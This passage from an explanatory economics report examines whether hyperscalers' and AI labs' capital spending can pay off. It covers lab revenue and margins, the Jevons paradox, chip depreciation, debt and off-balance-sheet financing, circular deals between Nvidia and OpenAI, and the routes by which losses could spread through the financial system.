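All of these surveys predate most of the labs' revenue. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than three times that in the third. Most of the third-quarter revenue came from customers who paid by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). These customers can cut their bills almost at once, so their continued use is better evidence of value than an annual subscription would be. It doesn't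 prove that they profit from AI, because a business can also buy AI for fear that its competitors will get more out of it.

### How two skeptics' arguments have fared

Ed Zitron, who writes a technology newsletter, made one of the best-known cases against the spending in *The Hater's Guide to the AI Bubble* (2025). He estimated that large technology companies would spend more than $560 billion over two years to earn about $35 billion from AI. His deeper objection was that every AI answer takes computing, so a heavy user can cost more than they pay, whereas an ordinary software company can serve one more customer for almost nothing. In October 2025, Zitron reported that Anthropic had spent $2.66 billion on AWS so far that year, more than the $2.55 billion he estimated it had earned in revenue.

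Anthropic has since shown that a lab can cover its costs, at least for a time. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. In the third it lost $567 million, after $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19%. Stock-based pay is a real cost to shareholders, so that margin overstates Anthropic's profitability. Zitron was right that costs would keep rising with use. The margin fell mainly because of expensive short-term computing.

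The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus put more weight on technical limits. He has long argued that large language models are unreliable, that making them bigger brings diminishing returns, and that labs with similar products would end up in a price war. In August 2024 he wrote that the generative AI bubble might be about to collapse.

The models kept improving instead. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates how long the software tasks that a model can complete half the time would take a person. The best result rose from about an hour in early 2025 to about five hours that November, and newer models have gone further. Marcus's prediction about prices was more accurate. Anthropic disclosed that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, and Nolan suggests that cheaper rivals may have forced Anthropic to make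 some of those cuts and discounts.

### What happens when AI gets cheaper

In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests at a small fraction of the price. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips, and on January 27 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

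Nadella replied by citing the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for the cheaper power. Cheaper AI might also lead customers to use more of it, but their total spending would rise only if the extra use more than offset the lower price.

Suppose customers buy 100 tasks at $1 each, and the price drops to 10 cents. If they now buy 500 tasks, their spending falls from $100 to $50. At 1,000 tasks they spend $100 again, and at 2,000 they spend $200. Spending rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If the quantity sold is proportional to *P*^(−*ε*), where *P* is the price and *ε* is the elasticity of demand, total spending is proportional to *P*^(1−*ε*), which rises as the price falls only when *ε* is greater than 1.

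The paradox is about how much computing people use, which can rise while revenue falls. In the example, suppose competition cuts the price per task by 90% and each task needs half as much computing as before. If customers go from 100 tasks to 500, they use two and a half times as much computing but pay half as much in total, which would leave the hyperscalers with full data centers and a worse business.

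Anthropic's recent results are more encouraging. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion in a quarter despite the $600 million in price cuts, so growing use more than made up for them. But better models also attracted customers, some of whom may have come from rivals, so these figures don't measure the whole market's elasticity. Meta is relying on efficiency too. It told investors that its AI agent, Muse, takes a lot of computing to run, but that it expects to improve Muse's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. That will help Meta's profits only to the extent that it can keep the savings rather than lower prices to compete.

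Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has repeatedly dismissed talk of a bubble. On the company's November 2025 earnings call, he said that Nvidia saw "something very different" and that cloud providers' GPUs had sold out. He has a strong financial interest in that view, since data centers brought in $107.6 billion in Nvidia's latest quarter, 93% of its revenue. Those sales confirm hyperscalers' undisputed demand for chips, but they also raise the amount Nvidia's customers must earn to justify their spending. At about $430 billion a year, the sales already exceed the pace behind Cahn's $1.5 trillion requirement.

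Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, gave the opposite view at a conference in Hong Kong in March 2025. He saw the beginnings of a bubble and worried about developers raising money for data centers without having customers lined up. Alibaba competes with the American clouds and cannot freely buy the best American chips, so Tsai had an interest in suggesting that they were spending too much. Yet Alibaba had just promised to spend more than $50 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. His warning applies best to speculative developers. Hyperscalers have plenty of customers today, but they too are building for demand several years away.

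### The case from future AI

Some people justify the spending by what they expect AI to become rather than by what it earns now. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected rapid progress toward AI that could do most cognitive work, and forecast worldwide AI investment of about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030.

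Aschenbrenner's spending figure for 2026 was, if anything, too low. The five hyperscalers' forecasts alone were about $600 billion above their spending before the boom. But a correct forecast of spending doesn't show that the spending was wise, and revenue is somewhat behind his projection. He suggested, as a naive extrapolation, that a large technology company could reach a $100 billion run rate from AI by mid-2026. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reached that by the autumn, and the hyperscalers don't report AI revenue in a way that shows whether any of them had.

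Rapid progress also makes today's products obsolete sooner. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for about four months in 2025. In *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI earned roughly $3 billion in that time after paying to run its models, but had probably spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. OpenAI also had to pay for sales and administration.

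On those numbers, GPT-5 was not in use long enough to earn back its development cost. The loss may still have been worthwhile if the research also improved later models, or if GPT-5 kept customers who would otherwise have left. Data centers are safer in this respect because a new model can run on the same chips as the old one. But under the argument from progress, investors have to keep funding the next model before the last one has paid off. That works only if revenue eventually grows faster than the cost of staying ahead.

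### What the spending implies about productivity

The 2.7-fold jump in AI productivity that Wachter and Wachter infer from capex rests on the assumption that the last dollar each firm invests just breaks even. In their model, the amount of capital that firms want is proportional to productivity, so firms that want twice as much capital must believe that productivity has doubled. The calculation then goes as follows:

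1. The five firms spent $155 billion in 2022. With a quarter of the equipment wearing out each year, spending at that rate would maintain a stock worth $620 billion.
2. If productivity rises by a factor *m*, the firms want a stock worth *m* × $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they have to build the difference and replace what wears out, which costs $620 billion × (1.75*m* − 0.75).
3. Actual and projected capex over those four years is $2,452 billion. Setting the two equal gives *m* ≈ 2.7.

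If the gain were any smaller, some of the investment would lose money. That gain implies that the AI sector's yearly output in the model would rise from $870 billion to about $2.3 trillion by the end of 2027. AWS, by comparison, has added about $52 billion to its run rate in the past year. More than two-fifths of the capex in the calculation is estimated spending for 2027, which the firms could still cut.

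Rivalry could distort the result, so the two economists repeat the calculation for each firm as if it would be the only survivor. The factors range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Each firm therefore needs a large gain to justify its own budget, but part of that gain may come at the other firms' expense.

Their model can show how much this matters. Under their assumption about capital's share of output, the desired capital stock is proportional to the return on capital raised to the power 1.5. Suppose that a fifth of the return on an extra dollar of capex now comes at rivals' expense, and that none did in 2022. Each firm's return is then 1.25 times the gain to the industry, so firms want 1.25^1.5, or about 1.4, times as much capital as productivity alone would justify. The implied productivity factor falls from 2.7 to 1.9. If half the return comes at rivals' expense, the factor falls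 to about 0.95, and the same capex implies no productivity gain.

The correction applies only if rivalry has intensified since 2022. If hyperscalers were already taking the same share of their returns from each other then, the effect would cancel out of the comparison. Market power could make the estimate too low, since firms that hold back capacity to keep prices high would invest less than the productivity gain justified. But the executives' remarks suggest that the fear of falling behind has grown since 2022, so 2.7 is more likely to be too high than too low as a measure of what they expect AI to add to the economy.

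## Who loses if the revenue comes late?

A company can be right about AI and still lose money on a data center, because servers age whether or not customers turn up. Suppose a company pays $100 for servers that last six years and expects them to earn $30 a year after running costs. At a 10% discount rate, those earnings are worth about $131 on the day of purchase, so the project is profitable. If the customers arrive two years late and then pay what the company expected, the servers have only four earning years left, and their earnings are worth $79 on the day of purchase, about a fifth less than the servers cost.

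The size of such losses depends on how long the chips stay useful. Who bears them depends on who paid for the equipment, and that has changed quickly since 2025.

### How long the chips last

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits by depreciating equipment too slowly, which he called "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He argued that companies should not be lengthening the assumed lives of servers when Nvidia's product cycle is two to three years. Burry estimated that the hyperscalers would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

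Companies publish how long they assume their servers will last, so any investor can redo the calculation with a different number, and "fraud" is the wrong word. But companies had lengthened those assumed lives, as Burry said. Alphabet and Microsoft both raised theirs from four years to six around 2023, and Meta raised its to five and a half in January 2025. That same month, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Amazon's change supports Burry's view that AI ages equipment faster, though five years is still much longer than three.

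Nvidia replied that customers use its chips for four to six years, and that A100s, which it launched in 2020, were still in full use. Michael Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, said that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, his company rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Burry answered that a chip can be in use without being profitable.

He had a point, because an owner keeps a chip running as long as the rent exceeds the running costs, even if the chip will never earn back its purchase price. Rental prices are therefore better evidence than utilization, and in 2026 they favored the companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, when the design was more than three years old. At that price a chip brings in about $20,600 a year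 and uses perhaps $1,000 of electricity. Anthropic's heavy use of expensive short-term computing suggests the market was still tight in the autumn.

But these prices come from a shortage. If demand fell short of expectations, customers would take the newest and most efficient chips first, and rents on old chips would fall the most. The servers' useful lives would therefore shorten just when their owners needed more time to recover their investment.

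If servers and networking made up 65% of Alphabet's $51.4 billion in third-quarter capex, it spent about $33.4 billion on them. That adds $5.6 billion a year to depreciation if the equipment is written off over six years, or $11.1 billion if it is written off over three. These figures are approximate because a small part of the capex was not technical infrastructure.

If Alphabet bought equipment at that pace for three years, the shorter life would add about $67 billion to depreciation in the third year. That is roughly two-fifths of its current annual operating income, annualized from the $40.6 billion that Gerut (2026) reports for the quarter in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. If spending stayed steady, the gap would then shrink and disappear by the sixth year, because the lifetime cancels out in the long run, as it does in Cahn's rule. But Alphabet would have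 three years' worth of working servers instead of six, and so about half as much computing capacity to sell.

### Where the money comes from now

Large technology companies used to pay for their investments out of what they earned. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes how the scale of AI spending pushed them toward debt. Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, Chittum reported. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and minus $9.1 billion in the third, although a European Commission fine and a build-up of chip inventory made the third-quarter figure worse. Meta's was also negative, so Microsoft was the only one of the four still generating more cash than it invested.

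The companies have issued bonds and equity to fill the gap. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all borrowing by investment-grade companies (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). A wider group of AI firms raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023 (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, *AI and the global economy*, 2026). Alphabet also raised $84.8 billion in equity in June 2026, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway.

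The companies have committed to much more through contracts. Alphabet has $924 billion in purchase commitments, about 1.8 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The payments are spread over many years and cover energy and inventory as well as computing capacity. Still, the commitments make it harder to cut spending if customers come later than expected. The BIS warns that shortages of power and chips can worsen over-investment, because firms sign long contracts to secure future supply.

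### Meta's Louisiana data center

Some of the borrowing doesn't appear on the hyperscalers' balance sheets. In October 2025 Meta moved its Hyperion data center in Louisiana into a joint venture, in which it owns 20% and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80%. A company set up for the funds' share borrowed about $27 billion by selling bonds, mostly to PIMCO. Meta will rent the finished site. It has a similar arrangement in Texas. According to Fitzgerald, the two projects should cost $41 billion, Meta has agreed to invest 20% of that, and its rent payments start in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana.

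Meta's first lease in Louisiana lasts only four years, after which Meta can renew or leave. The bonds run until 2049. To reassure lenders, Meta guaranteed the site's value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the site is worth less than the guaranteed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap. Any loss beyond the cap falls first on the Blue Owl funds and then on the bondholders.

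Meta has therefore gained some flexibility but kept much of the risk. The shortfall would appear in its accounts only after the project had gone wrong, which is why Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees warn that "leverage does not disappear by being out of sight". Other deals are harder to assess. *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a BIS warning that companies disclose the terms poorly and that borrowers may have pledged the same asset more than once.

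### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys from the supplier. The best-known case began in September 2025, when Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. That plan gave way to a simpler one. In early 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares in a larger funding round, and Jensen Huang said that the full $100 billion was probably "not in the cards". The money can travel as follows:

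1. Nvidia pays OpenAI for shares.
2. OpenAI pays Oracle for computing.
3. Oracle buys Nvidia chips to provide it.
4. Nvidia records the sale as revenue and still owns the OpenAI shares.

If OpenAI spent all $30 billion on new data centers and half of that went to chips, Nvidia would get back $15 billion in sales. That is about 3.5% of Nvidia's annual data-center revenue at its latest pace, so Nvidia is not creating most of its own demand this way.

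Suppliers in many industries finance their customers. A tractor maker lends to a farmer who will repay the loan from the harvest, and who would want a tractor even if the loan came from a bank. The arrangement becomes dangerous when the customer could neither pay from its own sales nor raise the money elsewhere. Lucent, a telecoms equipment maker, had promised more than $8 billion in customer financing by 2000, and lost both the loans and the sales when customers such as Winstar went bankrupt.

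OpenAI has tens of billions of dollars in revenue and many other investors, so it is a much stronger customer than Winstar was. Nvidia's 2025 agreement with CoreWeave comes closer to replacing missing demand. In a deal initially worth $6.3 billion, Nvidia promised that through April 2032 it would buy computing capacity CoreWeave could not sell to others. The less capacity other customers buy, the more Nvidia, which supplies CoreWeave's chips, has to buy itself.

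The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has examined 14 circular deals made since 2023. According to *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), the deals involve about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in future revenue commitments. Even if the recipients spent all of that funding on the promised purchases, they would need another $450 billion from customers or new investors. If one recipient ran into trouble, its suppliers' expected revenue, the value of their shares in it and the value of the debt would all fall. Jason Wu of the IMF has warned of this "triple whammy", according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026).

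### How much of the backlog depends on two labs

Hyperscalers often defend their spending by pointing to their backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the companies have not yet earned. Much of it comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion commercial backlog at the end of 2025. Oracle's reported $300 billion contract with OpenAI equaled more than half of the $523 billion backlog Oracle announced that December. In May 2026, *The Information* reported that Anthropic had agreed to spend $200 billion with Google, more than 40% of Google Cloud's backlog at the time.

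If a lab defaulted, its supplier would lose less than the full value of the contract. Microsoft, for example, could skip buying equipment it had not yet ordered and rent existing capacity to someone else. But if the lab ran short of money because demand for AI was weak, other tenants would be hard to find.

When the investor Brad Gerstner asked on a podcast in the autumn of 2025 how OpenAI could afford its commitments, Sam Altman, its chief executive, offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares. Altman answered more fully on X that November, writing that the commitments came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He expected OpenAI's annualized revenue to grow from more than $20 billion at the end of 2025 to hundreds of billions by 2030, and thought having too little computing power was a bigger and likelier risk than having too much. He also said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees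 for its data centers and should fail if it got things wrong.

Revenue has since grown about as fast as that answer required, to between $50 billion and $70 billion a year. But $1.4 trillion over eight years averages $175 billion a year. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a lower target of about $600 billion in computing spending through 2030, which is still about $120 billion a year. OpenAI can pay only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep covering the difference. If it failed, as Altman says it should after a bad enough mistake, its suppliers and their lenders would share the losses.

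### Railways, fiber and chips

Investors have lost fortunes before on technologies that succeeded.

| | Britain's railways, 1840s | US telecoms fiber, 1990s | AI data centers, 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main funding** | Shares, paid for in installments | Bonds, bank loans and shares | Company cash, with growing debt |
| **Life of the assets** | Many decades | Decades for the cable | About six years for servers, longer for buildings |
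| **Early use** | Growing traffic | A few percent of the fiber in use by 2002 | Shortage of capacity |
| **Investors' losses** | Share prices fell by about two-thirds from 1845 to 1850 | About $2 trillion in market value, and many bankruptcies | Not yet known |

The hyperscalers look safer than the telecoms companies because they have large profits from other businesses and customers already use what they build. Use alone does not protect investors, though. The railways carried passengers, but their shareholders had paid for more lines than the traffic could support at a good return.

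Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, argued in October 2025 that AI was in an "industrial bubble", which he considered much less harmful than a financial bubble because society keeps the inventions. He gave the example of biotechnology in the 1990s, when many investors lost money but some companies produced life-saving drugs. Bezos owns a large stake in Amazon, so he benefits if people see overspending as useful. His argument is also about society's gains, which don't compensate bondholders for their losses.

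In November 2025, Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter *Stratechery*, examined what an AI bubble would leave behind. He accepted that the chips would not last and put more hope in new chip factories and power plants, and in the innovations that come from so many people working on one problem. Cahn had rejected the railway comparison in 2024, arguing that a railway between two cities faces few direct competitors and lasts for generations, whereas data centers compete on price and each new generation of chips makes the last one less valuable.

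If trains run from the first year, $100 of railroad track that lasts 40 years is worth $131, the same as the $100 of servers at the start of this section. A two-year delay reduces the track's value to about $107, which is still more than it cost, while the servers lose money. Some AI spending resembles track, such as the 35% of Alphabet's technical investment that went into data-center buildings. After a crash, a new owner could fill those buildings with better chips, but the original investors might have to sell the buildings at a low price.

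### How the losses could spread

Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees compared AI investment with earlier investment booms in January 2026, and it did not look unusually large. At around 1% of US GDP, it was about half the size of the rise in IT investment in the 1990s and less than a fifth of Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s. The hyperscalers' spending has since roughly doubled. But a boom's size is an imperfect guide to the slowdown that follows, because the sharpest slowdown in their sample came after the dot-com boom, one of the smaller ones.

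How far the damage goes depends on debt. In a BIS model that treats the boom as a contest, Rungcharoenkitkul finds that losses in forced sales grow with debt because AI hardware is so specialized. Suppose a firm has $100 of servers and a slump halves their resale price. If it borrowed $20, it can repay its lenders and the shareholders take the loss. If it borrowed $80, the lenders lose $30 even after it sells everything, and the sale pushes down prices for the next firm in trouble. Using a network analysis, he also shows that one firm's failure could spread to others, especially if a few large firms are at the center of the deals.

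Microsoft or Alphabet could survive a large write-off. The construction and engineering firms that build for them have comparatively weak balance sheets, according to the BIS, and would lose orders as soon as hyperscalers cut back. Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies and hold the loans themselves, had about $200 billion outstanding to AI-related firms in 2025. They charged those firms an interest margin of 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees infer that lenders may be underestimating the risk or that shareholders may be expecting too much. But both groups could be right, because lenders have to worry only about default and don't share in the gains if a borrower does very well.

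The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, is the newest official warning. It describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another, though it notes that spillovers between markets have been limited so far. Earlier that month, Bank governor Andrew Bailey listed late profits among the ways AI investment could threaten financial stability, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

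Investors have become more worried too. In Bank of America's November survey of 169 fund managers, a record 38% said companies were over-investing, and 52% expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months (John, 2026, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*). Only 16% wanted companies to spend more, and hyperscaler bonds were the managers' most common answer when asked where a credit crisis might start (*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006*, 2026). Yet on balance these managers still held more technology stock than their benchmarks, and total hyperscaler spending could still rise even if one company cut its own.

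Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on October 29, the day after its third-quarter results, erasing about $500 billion of market value in its worst trading day ever. Capex was one reason, but search revenue also grew only 12% when analysts had expected 15%, and an $8.7 billion paper loss on investments reduced earnings. Microsoft reported $45.2 billion in quarterly capex the same day as Alphabet, and its shares rose about 4% in late trading because Azure was growing so quickly.

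Even if capex caused the entire fall in a company's share price, the investment could still be rational. The price reflects what investors now expect the company to earn, and they may have learned that the race will cost more than they thought. As in the two-firm example, a company can be right to keep spending even when the race leaves it poorer.
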